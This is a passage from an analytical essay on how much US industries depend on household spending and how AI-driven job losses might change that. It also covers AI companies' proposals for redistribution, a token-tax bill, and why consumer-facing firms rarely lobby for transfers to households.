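Each term is one step further back in the supply chain. In the cloud example, the 60% is part of Af and the chatbots' 10% is part of A²f. The terms shrink because an industry's inputs cost less than its output sells for, and they sum to (I − A)⁻¹f.

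The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used this method in *Consumer spending and US employment from the recession through 2022* to estimate that consumer spending supported 85.5 million jobs in 2012, equal to 64% of employees outside farming. The table shows each industry's direct sales to households, in 2005 prices, and the share of its jobs that consumer spending supported. The shares are consumer-related jobs divided by the industry's total employment.

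| Industry | Direct sales to households, 2012 | Share of jobs that depended on consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | $1,149 billion | 95% |
| Information (telecoms, media, software) | $483 billion | 71% |
| Transport and warehousing | $190 billion | 62% |
| Professional and business services | $196 billion | 57% |
| Wholesale trade | $419 billion | 56% |
| Manufacturing | $1,064 billion | 43% |
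| Mining | Under $0.1 billion | 23% |
| Construction | $0 | 8% |

These figures are old. BLS has published newer tables, but it took them down in February 2026 because of a data error, according to its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. Consumers supported between 60% and 64% of all American jobs from 1977 to 2012, so the figures are probably still a fair guide to most industries, though a poor one to industries that have since grown by building data centres.

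The professional and business services sector includes law firms, accountants, temporary staffing agencies and computer consultants. It accounted for only about 2% of households' direct purchases, but more than half of its jobs depended on consumers. Though mining companies sold almost nothing to households, nearly a quarter of their jobs depended on consumers.

The figure for construction understates how much the industry depends on consumers. Statisticians count a new house as investment even when a family buys it. They also count new supermarkets, and data centres that will run checkout software, as investment. The tables therefore record who pays for a building now but leave out the consumer spending that will eventually justify it.

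Firms that sell to other businesses can also depend on consumers abroad. *Whose Households?* (Gan, 2026) traced the output of private services such as trade, transport and consulting in 76 economies. In the median economy, domestic households supported 55% of this output in 1995 and 50% in 2018. Much of the lost support moved abroad, and domestic and foreign households together still supported most of the output in 75 of the 76 economies. A consultant whose clients export toys depends on foreign parents' spending, so government transfers to households in the consultant's own country would bring in little business.

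### How automation changes the link

Input-output analysis assumes that a firm's purchases change in proportion to its sales, for example that a shop selling a fifth less also buys a fifth less of everything. AI changes that proportion, because a retailer that replaces staff with software buys more from its suppliers for each dollar it sells.

Suppose a retailer sells $100 million of goods a year and spends $12 million on wages and $2 million on computing. Its sales fall to $80 million, and it responds by automating, which cuts wages to $4 million and raises its computing bill to $6 million. The cloud company's sales to the retailer triple even though the retailer's own sales have fallen by a fifth. But only $4 million of wages remain to replace, and after that the cloud company's sales to the retailer can grow only if the retailer does. Automation therefore delays the harm to sellers of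 computing power, perhaps by several years, and they could feel safest while their customers are in trouble.

Some business suppliers would suffer much earlier because they charge for each employee who uses their product. One example is ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work. My Stock Market Stories' *Companies, sectors, countries and regions affected in “THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS”* (2026) summarises a scenario that the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026, in which ServiceNow's customers cut staff and cancel licences, and its new sales collapse. The same reasoning applies to office landlords, workplace caterers and payroll processors. A universal basic income would not bring back these firms' sales, because laid-off workers would not spend it on things that employers buy for their staff. These firms have more reason to support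 shorter working weeks or an automation tax, which could keep people in jobs.

Google and Meta earn most of their money by selling advertising to businesses, but those businesses pay to reach people who can buy things. If a carmaker's potential customers lost their salaries, advertising to them would be worth little, however many hours they spent online. But like Amazon, both companies could also gain from layoffs, because they build AI.

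### Whose spending matters most?

The tables treat all household spending alike, although rich households do much of it. In the best-known estimate, Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics calculated that the top tenth of earners accounted for 49.2% of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1989, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's later changed its method to account for taxes and estimated the share for 2025 as a whole at 45.8%. By June 2026 Zandi put the share of the top fifth, households with more than $175,000 a year, at nearly 60%, according to Benzinga's *Mark Zandi Says Top 20% Of Americans Now Account For Nearly 60%* (2026).

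His figures are probably too high. The economist Antoine Levy pointed out that the top tenth receives only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). If households as a whole save 5% of that income, the top tenth's 45.8% share of spending would equal about 43.5% of all after-tax income. Even if the top tenth receives 37%, it would have to spend 18% more than its after-tax income. Some rich people do spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but rich households usually save more than others.

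The official survey puts the top tenth's share of consumer spending at 23%, which is probably too low. Respondents forget a lot of their spending, and people with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. According to Horwich, the survey's total has fallen to less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts. Zandi told Bloomberg that he trusted the upward trend in his data more than the level. But the survey's shares have barely changed in decades, so the trend is also in dispute.

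Firms that sell to households should assume the true figure lies between the two. Even in the official survey, the top 30% of households account for more than half of all spending, and the bottom half accounts for less than 30%.

Rich and poor households also buy different things. In the official survey, the richest fifth of households spends a little over twice as much on groceries as the poorest fifth, roughly five times as much on restaurants and vehicles, and an even larger multiple on flights and hotels. The two groups spend about the same on rent, because most of the richest fifth own their homes.

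### Analysts and factory workers

A factory closure mostly eliminates low and middle wages, so local landlords and grocers lose customers. If AI replaces well-paid office staff, airlines, restaurants and carmakers would lose more. Martin Ford, who has long argued that automation will require a basic income, told Quartz that the effect would be "sort of the opposite" of the pandemic's (*AI is coming for our jobs*). In 2020 office staff mostly kept their salaries and worked from home, while waiters and shop assistants lost their jobs.

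A basic income would also replace a much smaller share of what highly paid households used to spend than of what lower-paid households did. Suppose one company lays off 30 analysts who earn $160,000 each and another lays off 120 factory workers who earn $40,000 each. Each company cuts $4.8 million in annual pay. A basic income of $12,000 a year per person would replace 30% of the factory workers' lost pay but only 7.5% of the analysts'. The analysts probably have savings that would delay the fall in their spending, but the payments would do little to sustain it once the savings ran out.

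White-collar job losses would not remove all rich customers, because some live on their assets. *The Top 20% Are Carrying the U.S. Economy. Here's the Split* (Saaka, 2026) quotes the consultancy Oxford Economics, which expected rising wealth to lift spending mainly among older and richer households, especially on travel, leisure and new vehicles. If AI raised share prices while it cut salaries, a cruise line might lose 45-year-old managers as customers but keep retired shareholders. Its interest in redistribution would depend on which group booked more cabins, and it might care more about share prices than about wages.

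There was little sign of such a fall in spending by late 2026. White-collar employment at American public companies had dropped by 3.5% in the three years to mid-2025, according to EMARKETER's *Fewer white-collar workers could mean softer retail sales ahead*, which linked the cuts mainly to economic pessimism. But consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Political Wire's *Americans Spend as if They Aren’t Anxious About Costs* (2026). It stalled in October, according to Bramwell's *U.S. Consumers Press Pause After Strong Spending Last Quarter* (2026), though one flat month is weak evidence of a trend.

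### Must total demand fall?

Citrini Research's scenario is written as a memo from June 2028. AI has replaced many office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, American share prices have fallen by 38%, and the economy is in a deflationary spiral, according to Fortune (2026). Its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it had contributed to a fall in the stock market that week.

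*Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) centers on "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. According to notes on the essay, companies earn record profits and put them back into computing power. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because money spent on computing power does circulate. It pays chipmakers, electricians and power stations, and their staff buy groceries.

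But much of that money leaves the country. AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). When a dollar goes to a Taiwanese chip factory instead of an American clerk's wages, that dollar is lost to most American shops.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the best-known reply. It argued that automation lowers costs, as steam power and electricity did. Companies then either cut prices, which lets customers buy more, or earn higher profits, which they can invest. If output rises, some part of demand must rise too, because total output equals total spending in the national accounts.

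This is correct as accounting, but it assumes that output rises. If companies could not sell what the machines made, they would produce less, and the accounts would balance at a lower level of output. It also concerns the total, while a retailer cares about its own part.

Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from wages to profits. Workers would have spent $95 billion of it on consumer goods. Owners spend $30 billion on consumer goods, and companies invest $45 billion. Total demand falls by $20 billion, or by $35 billion at home if a third of the investment is spent on imports. If companies invested $65 billion, total demand would not fall, but sellers of consumer goods would still lose $65 billion a year.

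Lower prices would help some families. A family whose pay falls by 10% can buy as much as before if prices also fall by 10%, although its mortgage payments stay the same. Lower prices don't help a family with no pay if it still cannot afford the goods.

Central banks would probably cut interest rates if demand fell, making it cheaper to borrow for houses, cars and machines. Lower rates help less when the people who need money have no income to borrow against, and rates cannot go far below zero. Governments could also borrow and send out cheques, as the United States did in the pandemic. In a severe slump that would be the most effective response to Citrini's scenario, but it is also the redistribution that consumer industries would lobby for. Expecting governments to prevent the spiral therefore means assuming that the lobbying succeeds or that politicians act without it.

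Citadel Securities also cited evidence from early 2026 that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*. That is a fair objection to anyone who thought the crisis had begun, but it is weak evidence about 2028, when AI will be able to do much more.

### An economy that runs on investment

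In the long run, firms might sell mostly to other firms that are building more machines. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless governments intervene. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, but Trammell and Patel ask in *Capital in the 22nd Century* whether he could be right about a future in which robots do the work. Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so more machines have tended to raise wages. If machines could run and build other machines, adding more would no longer tend to raise wages, and income would go to the machines' owners.

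Their essay is about who would own the wealth, but the same assumption determines who would be left to sell to. Suppose $100 of machines makes $40 of goods a year without any workers, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If the owners spend half of all output on new machines, the economy grows by

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.10, or 10% a year

In a hypothetical economy where nobody earns a wage, $1,000 billion of machines produces $400 billion of output a year. The owners buy $200 billion of consumer goods and $200 billion of machines, so every firm that makes what they want has buyers. If the owners spent only a tenth of output on consumer goods, the economy would grow 26% a year. Their consumption would start at $40 billion, but after about twelve years it would be higher than in the first case.

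An economy without mass consumers is therefore possible in theory, but only if owners always want more machines, whether to consume more later, to gain power or to keep up with rivals. If they decided they had enough and bought only replacements, the machine makers' sales would halve in a single year, from $200 billion to $100 billion.

Real economies show the same instability on a smaller scale. Jobs that depended on investment made up about an eighth of American employment in 2007 but 61% of the net loss of jobs by 2010. They fell by 28%, while jobs that depended on consumers fell by under 4%. Gan finds a similar pattern across countries. Investment and exports support 39% of private services in the median economy but account for 59% of the variation in their growth. China comes closest to an economy that runs on investment, but even there households support 49% of services, while investment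 at home and abroad supports 37%.

The usual objection to Trammell and Patel's argument is that machines will not replace people in everything. If customers still want human nurses, teachers and musicians, those services will become expensive compared with machine-made goods, and the people who provide them will earn money to spend. Another objection is that abundant machines might earn their owners low returns, for instance if land or energy ran short. Both objections make it less likely that firms will stop depending on ordinary consumers entirely, but investment could still take a much larger share of sales for several decades.

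In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from current investment that AI could make up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030. That range is wide enough to support almost any view of how much a chipmaker depends on consumers.

### How long could they do without shoppers?

Wholesalers, parcel carriers, packaging makers and card-payment companies would lose business within months if household spending fell, because their business follows retail sales. They have nearly as much reason as retailers to want households to have money. Arms manufacturers could do without consumer spending for as long as governments could pay them, but a government that relies on income tax would lose revenue as wages fell.

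Chipmakers and builders of data centres could keep up their sales until AI developers ran out of investors' money. Suppose the developers spend $100 billion a year on computing and earn $40 billion from their own customers. If their revenue grows by half each year, investors have to cover $110 billion in shortfalls over three years ($60 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion) before revenue exceeds computing costs. If revenue stays at $40 billion because consumers are buying less from the developers' customers, the same $110 billion lasts 22 months, and the developers then have to cut their orders by 60%.

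The chipmaker's shareholders could react much sooner, since they would sell when they expected orders to fall. Its executives, whose pay usually includes shares, might then start to worry about household incomes while the factories were still fully booked.

A supplier worried about consumer spending would not necessarily support transfers. In the supermarket chain's example, households spent $90 billion of a $100 billion transfer. Suppose two cents of each dollar they spend reach cloud companies through the shops and banks that use them. A cloud company with a third of that market gains $600 million in sales and, at a 30% margin, $180 million in profit. It would come out ahead only if it paid less than 0.18% of the tax that funds the transfer. Its share of a tax on AI output could easily be 5%, or $5 billion, so it would have more reason to oppose the bill than to support it, even though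 it would benefit from its customers' customers receiving the money.

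## Could consumer-dependent firms outweigh the others in politics?

Consumer-dependent firms probably could not outweigh the others alone, and by late 2026 they had hardly tried. The most prominent corporate calls for redistribution had come from AI developers, which would bear much of the cost, while retailers and other consumer industries had mostly asked for training programmes and lighter rules on AI. This is the opposite of what one would expect if firms' positions depended only on whether they sold to consumers or to other businesses. However, there is little public sign that the developers lobbied for any bill that would carry out the proposals they had published.

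### What AI developers have proposed

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate many white-collar jobs, especially junior ones. According to *UBI* (2025), a blog post about the interview, he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, to offset the losses.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei was more specific about the benefits than he had been a year earlier, but vaguer about the tax. He proposed tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job. If the insurance covered half the gap, someone whose pay fell from $80,000 a year to $50,000 would receive $15,000. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he expected a large part of the workforce to need long-term support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital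 gains tax could then pay for a universal basic income. He gave no rates and did not define "relevant companies".

Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the essay of the same title. The framework ties each set of measures to a level of unemployment.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff, and investment accounts that more people could open and that could hold stakes in AI companies |
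| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for particular sectors, relief for basic needs, incentives to spread layoffs over time |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, and perhaps a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or a distribution of shares |

The new taxes appear only in the last row. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, so if "unprecedented" is meant literally, AI companies would not pay the taxes until unemployment was worse than in the Depression. Anthropic also says it is willing to help fund its recommendations. It has pledged $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for fellowships, but this does not commit it to any tax.

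Anthropic does not fit a division of firms by customer. About 80% of its revenue in 2025 came from businesses, so a fall in household spending would reach it slowly, through its customers' customers. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes the economist Robert Reich, who hopes that AI executives will realise how much they need a public that can afford their products. But a developer that sells to businesses would recover only a few cents of each dollar it paid in tax, so demand alone gives it little reason to volunteer to pay it.

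Anthropic's publications suggest other motives. Amodei describes public hostility to data centres as an outlet for wider economic anxiety, and warns that this anxiety will surface indirectly if nobody offers convincing solutions. A company that expects a backlash could gain from redistribution even if it sold nothing to consumers. Anthropic also writes that voluntary action cannot replace a government response "that holds companies to the same standard". John Fielden wanted a ten-hour law for all mills for the same reason. Amodei may also simply believe that displaced workers should have an income, which would fit his published arguments too.

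OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its own paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper's best-known idea is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI's growth. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The paper leaves open how the fund would be financed.

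That difference matters a great deal to an AI company's owners. Suppose a fund acquires 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. If the developer must give the fund the shares, its owners lose $50 billion. If the government buys them with $50 billion raised from other taxpayers, the owners lose nothing, and the purchase may raise the share price. An AI company could sincerely support the second kind of fund and fight the first. OpenAI has not had to choose, since it calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them.

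Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has shifted from supporting cash payments to supporting broader ownership. In 2016 he announced that he would help fund a study of basic income, which later took place in Illinois and Texas. According to Knight, he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", an allotment of computing power for each person. Elon Musk still promises a "universal high income" and says that nobody will need to save.

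The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*, from mid-2025, objects that a basic income needs a government to enact it, and that Washington was then cutting benefits. Musk is the clearest example of the problem, because in early 2025 he led the Trump administration's drive to cut federal spending. That is hard to reconcile with campaigning for the largest transfer programme in American history.

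### What other businesses have asked for

The main business associations treat AI's effect on jobs as a matter of skills. In written testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce in June 2026, Durbin (2026) asked Congress for a single national privacy law, light rules for low-risk uses of AI and faster permits for data centres and power lines. In his proposed AI framework, the principle about workers called for "education, training, and reskilling" but did not mention income for people who could not find another job.

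The Business Roundtable, whose members are chief executives of large companies, takes a similar position. In *Policy Recommendations For a Strong U.S. Workforce*, it asks Congress to renew the main federal training law and let student grants pay for short job courses. In September 2026 it held a forum on opportunity for workers in the age of AI. Its chair that year, Chuck Robbins, ran Cisco, which sells networking equipment to businesses, but its members also include the heads of some of the country's largest retailers and banks.

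At Davos in January 2026, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase warned that laying off a whole occupation at once, such as lorry drivers, could cause civil unrest. He suggested phasing in the technology and helping people with retraining, relocation and income support. He was concerned about social order rather than his customers' spending, though a bank that holds car loans and credit-card debt would also lose money if many borrowers stopped earning. He was answering a question in an interview, and JPMorgan is not known for lobbying on displaced workers' incomes.

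Retailers have said still less about replacing lost wages. Walmart's chief executive said in September 2025 that AI would change every job and that the company expected to keep its headcount roughly level while it grew. Retail associations have been more active on AI regulation, where they have sided with technology companies. A 2025 list published by the Senate Commerce Committee, apparently of supporters of a proposed freeze on state AI laws, includes the National Retail Federation and the two main landlords' associations, along with Google, Meta and the US Chamber. In Illinois, retail, restaurant and hotel associations joined technology groups in a 2026 letter, organised by the technology lobby TechNet (2026), against a state bill that they said would discourage investment.

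Shops use AI to forecast demand, set prices and answer customers, so they share AI developers' interest in permissive rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) encourages them to see this shared interest in its list of technology priorities, where it defends data centres partly on the ground that online shopping and card payments depend on them.

Companies have put some money into helping workers through RAISE US, a non-profit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). If AI displaced a million people, $500 million would come to $500 each. The group's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America, and General Motors, UPS and Mastercard are also involved. It includes both firms that sell to households and firms that sell to other businesses. The group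 is exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage employers to keep people in work.

One business group, Leadership Now Project, has asked for more than training. Its *Business Plan for America* recommends longer and wider unemployment insurance and benefits that people can take from job to job. But Leadership Now is made up of individual business leaders and does not represent an industry, so its plan does not show that any company will spend money to get the law changed.

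The simplest explanation for companies' general silence is that most had not yet seen mass layoffs. JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys opinion about companies, reports that only 19% of corporate leaders had made significant job cuts. It suggests this is why most firms have not built programmes for displaced workers. A retailer whose sales are still growing has even less reason to campaign for a new transfer.

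### The bill to tax AI tokens

The clearest test so far came in August 2026, when three Democratic members of Congress, led by Greg Casar of Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies to fund jobs in housebuilding, infrastructure, childcare and care for the elderly. Each company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%.

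A developer with $50 billion of AI revenue would owe $1.5 billion on the revenue measure. It would owe more on the token measure only if officials valued its tokens at more than $75 billion, or 1.5 times its revenue. That could happen if it charged customers a flat monthly fee and some of them used tokens worth far more than the fee.

The tax would do little to prevent layoffs at these rates. In the seven-firm layoff model, the tax that stops firms from automating too much equals 0.30 of a wage per task, as much as the AI costs. A 3% tax on the AI would add only 0.009 of a wage, so each firm would automate 64.1% of its tasks instead of 65%. Most of the bill's effect would come from the jobs it paid for, although its sponsors say it would save jobs by helping to offset the tax advantages of automation.

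Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) lists two public-sector unions, two campaign groups and several policy experts as supporters, but no business association. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had floated a token tax fifteen months earlier. The company's silence does not prove that he changed his mind, since a company may decline to comment on a bill it expects to fail, but it shows that an executive can suggest a tax without his company publicly backing one.

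Two well-known technologists were friendlier to the idea. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots because the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax, several times the rate in the bill. DuckDuckGo serves ordinary consumers and buys AI from others. It is also much smaller than Google, which would probably pay far more, so Weinberg may have been motivated by public spirit, a wish to raise a rival's costs, or both.

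Ordinary consumer-facing firms had reason to stay out. Suppose AI companies pay $6 billion a year in tax on $200 billion of taxable revenue. If two-thirds of the tax becomes wages and the new employees spend 90% of their pay, consumer-facing firms receive $3.6 billion in sales and, at a 10% margin, $360 million in profit. But if AI companies pass half the tax on to their customers, and consumer-facing firms buy a third of all AI services, those firms pay $1 billion more for AI. As a group they would be $640 million worse off, before counting any sales saved because fewer people were out of work.

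The bill would also tax some of these firms directly. Companies can download "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers, so there may be no AI developer to tax. The company using the model would then pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. A supermarket chain that replaced its call centre with a free Chinese model, for example, would owe the tax. The chain would notice this tax before it calculated the benefit of the new jobs.

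Housebuilders and care providers had more to gain, because the programme would pay for what they sell. The grants would go to states, cities, non-profits, unions and colleges, which could hire private contractors. Housebuilders and care providers resemble the landlords who campaigned for rent support in 2020, but no association from either industry is on the list of sponsors.

Other proposals would cost AI companies much more. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. The owners of a developer worth $500 billion would lose $250 billion, compared with $30 billion over twenty years from a token tax of $1.5 billion a year. If backing the token tax would reliably prevent the Sanders plan, the developer should back it once it thinks the plan has more than a 12% chance of passing (30 / 250). No large developer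 had done so by the autumn, which suggests that they thought both taxes unlikely.

Think tanks were mostly sceptical of special taxes on AI. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expected such a tax to slow the adoption of AI while perhaps raising too little to help much with the national debt. They preferred higher taxes on all income from capital. These would cover most of the gains from automation, but supermarket owners would pay them too, so consumer industries would have one less reason to support them.

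The Tax Foundation warned that two proposals to end tax breaks for American data centres could drive investment abroad. This is structural power, and the AI companies did not have to make the threat themselves. The threat may be weaker than it sounds. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, predicts that American demand is strong enough for companies to build them without subsidies.

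### Companies that use AI form their own lobby

Some large consumer-facing firms organised around AI in November 2026, but as users of the technology. FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council and complained in an open letter that corporate America had been left out of the conversation about AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

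One of their concerns is that AI developers have to report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, also worries about what happens if a developer or the government abruptly shuts down a model that an airline or bank has built into critical systems. Mills describes no proposal on pay, benefits or retraining for displaced workers. Jobs come up as a problem of persuasion, because executives think doomsday predictions about employment were a poor way to introduce AI, and the council hopes to make a better case for AI's benefits.

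General Motors and United sell much of their output to households, while GE Aerospace sells jet engines to airlines and governments. All three could join the same council because they agree about access to AI models. They would probably disagree about a basic income funded by a tax on company profits, since General Motors could recover some of the cost through car sales and GE Aerospace would recover very little.

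Eight software companies, including Salesforce and Docusign, founded the AI Integrators Council to represent firms that build AI into other products, according to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Launch AI Integrators Council to Guide AI Policy*. Businesses have so far grouped themselves by whether they develop AI, build it into products or use it, and no comparable council exists for firms whose sales depend on customers' wages.

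### Why few beat many

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why some interests organise and others do not. Suppose a campaign costs C and raises the chance of success by p, and success is worth V to the whole group. A member that would receive a fraction F of the gain will pay for the campaign alone only if

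F × p × V > C

In a group of a few large firms, this often holds for at least one of them. In a group of thousands, F is tiny, and each firm waits for another to act.

The token tax shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose five developers would each owe $1.2 billion of the $6 billion, and a $30 million campaign lowers the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

| Who campaigns | Yearly stake in the bill | Value of a ten-point change in its chances |
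|---|---|---|
| One of five AI developers | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| A supermarket chain with 5% of the extra sales | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| All consumer-facing firms together | $360 million | $36 million |

The table is based on the generous assumption that developers absorb the whole tax. Any single developer's gain would cover the cost of the campaign four times over. The supermarket chain's gain would not come close to covering it, and all the consumer-facing firms together would only just break even, and only if every firm contributed.

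Olson noticed that large groups can still organise if they offer members something that non-members do not get. Trade associations sell insurance, run conferences and give legal advice, and shops join for those services. The lobbying comes with the membership, so an association can lobby on questions its members hardly think about, but it has to avoid positions that would make its biggest contributors leave.

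In a hypothetical association of 100 companies, a tax on AI to fund household transfers would bring 80 retailers $1 million each, cost five technology companies $200 million each and leave the rest unaffected. The five technology companies pay 30% of the dues. If the association supports the tax, they may resign and take that money with them. If it opposes the tax, the retailers each miss out on $1 million, which is probably not enough to make them resign. The association will most likely oppose the tax or keep quiet, even though four-fifths of its members would benefit.

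Members of a business association can easily agree to oppose all new taxes, because they all pay taxes and may fear being taxed next. The clause on open-weight models gives retailers a concrete reason for that fear. Associations do sometimes support redistribution when others bear the cost, as several state chambers of commerce did when the federal government funded Medicaid expansion.

### Lobbying and election money

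Consumer industries spend little on politics for their size. The figures below are rough totals for US federal lobbying in 2024, based on disclosures that the research group OpenSecrets compiles.

| Sector | Approximate spending | Interest in household incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $740 million | Strong for health cover, weaker for cash |
| Finance, insurance and property | $600 million | Lenders and landlords need tenants and borrowers with an income, but investment firms own much of the capital that new taxes would reach |
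| Technology, telecoms and media | Over $500 million | Divided, since it includes AI developers, phone companies and advertisers |
| Retail | Well under $100 million | Strong, but retailers also employ many low-paid people |
| Food and drink | Well under $100 million | Strong for food benefits |

These totals show how much each industry could spend on lobbying for redistribution, not how much it would. Drug companies account for about half of the health industry's lobbying spending, and they lobby mostly about prices and patents. The National Association of Realtors spent about $86 million and the US Chamber about $76 million, each about as much as the whole retail industry or more. Estate agents would lose business if people could no longer afford homes, but they earn nothing from a benefit that covers only groceries or rent.

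AI developers still spent little on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million in 2025, while Meta, which also develops AI, spent about $26 million on all its interests. They committed more money to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million by early 2026. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Both sums are large compared with what retailers spend on federal lobbying in a year.

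The stated purpose of this money was to shape AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted a single national policy instead of differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Bores also came to support direct payments funded by a token tax. A fund that opposes a candidate because of his safety law can therefore defeat a supporter of redistribution without mentioning redistribution.

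Anthropic was on the other side of the regulatory fight. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation cost money and made enemies, so it is much better evidence of what Anthropic wants from regulation than the company's essay is of what taxes it would accept. Anthropic had put nothing comparable behind a bill to support displaced workers' incomes.

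### What would make consumer firms break away?

Retailers have beaten a richer sector before. In 2010 they asked Congress to limit the fees that banks charged shops for debit-card payments. The banks had far more money for lobbying, but the Senate adopted the limit by 64 votes to 33, and the banks failed to delay it the following year. The average fee at large banks fell from about 44 cents to about 24 cents a payment, which would save a chain with 500 million debit payments a year about $100 million.

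The retailers' gain in that fight was large, certain and easy to calculate. The money went straight to their profits rather than to households that might spend it elsewhere, and the retailers paid no tax for it. They also worked through a separate coalition of merchants, so the broad business associations did not have to choose between retailers and banks. A coalition for transfers to households could also organize separately, but it could promise each retailer at most a share of the money.

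Leaving an association is riskier and may change little. In 2009 several energy companies and Apple left the US Chamber because it opposed a climate bill, and Nike left its board. The Chamber did not change its position, and the bill died in the Senate the next year. One of the companies that left, Exelon, owned many nuclear plants and stood to profit from a price on carbon. A retailer would probably also need a large, direct gain to leave an association over AI.

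Displacement could create such a stake. Walmart sells nearly $500 billion of goods a year in the United States. If its sales fell by 3% because its customers had lost their wages, it would lose about $14 billion in revenue and, at a 10% margin, $1.4 billion in profit. That is more than a large developer would owe under the token tax example. A loss that large could justify running a campaign alone, and Walmart's managers would see it in every quarter's results. The company might still respond first by cutting costs through more automation.

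Even then, the other side would have reason to spend more. If AI companies paid for all of the earlier $100 billion transfer, of which households spend 90%, they would lose $100 billion, while consumer-facing firms would earn between $9 billion at a 10% margin and $22.5 billion at a 25% margin. The AI companies would therefore be willing to spend between four and eleven times as much to stop the transfer as all the country's shops, landlords and restaurants together would spend to pass it, however well those firms organised.

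Households would gain $100 billion, and they vote, so consumer firms could matter most as allies of people who already want the transfer. If AI companies warn that a tax will drive investment abroad, legislators could point to employers in their own districts who support the tax. Shops and restaurants are in every district and cannot move abroad. Landlords and tenants similarly worked together in 2020, when Congress provided rent support.

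AI developers could try to divide such a coalition by proposing a tax on every business that uses AI. That would put most retailers, restaurants and landlords back on the developers' side.

AI developers could also disagree among themselves. If one of them backed a tax that bound all its rivals equally, it would lose little ground to them, and its support would weaken the claim that the tax would ruin the industry. Anthropic's publications make it the most likely candidate. But a single developer's support would help a bill more than it would help the developer, which is Olson's collective action problem again. The best available evidence of how strong that problem is comes from Anthropic, which was silent on an actual token tax fifteen months after Amodei suggested one.

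## What might firms prefer to redistribution?

Business leaders sometimes oppose policies that would raise their own companies' profits. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), Kalecki observed that big business fought government spending on jobs during the Depression in the United States, France, and Germany before Hitler. This puzzled him because the spending would have increased companies' sales, and the government could have paid for it by borrowing instead of taxing profits.

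He thought one reason was political power. When companies lose confidence, they invest less and people lose their jobs, so a government that fears unemployment has to keep companies confident. This gives companies a form of structural power. Once a government learns to create jobs with its own spending, it has less reason to fear a loss of confidence, and business leaders lose some of their influence over policy.

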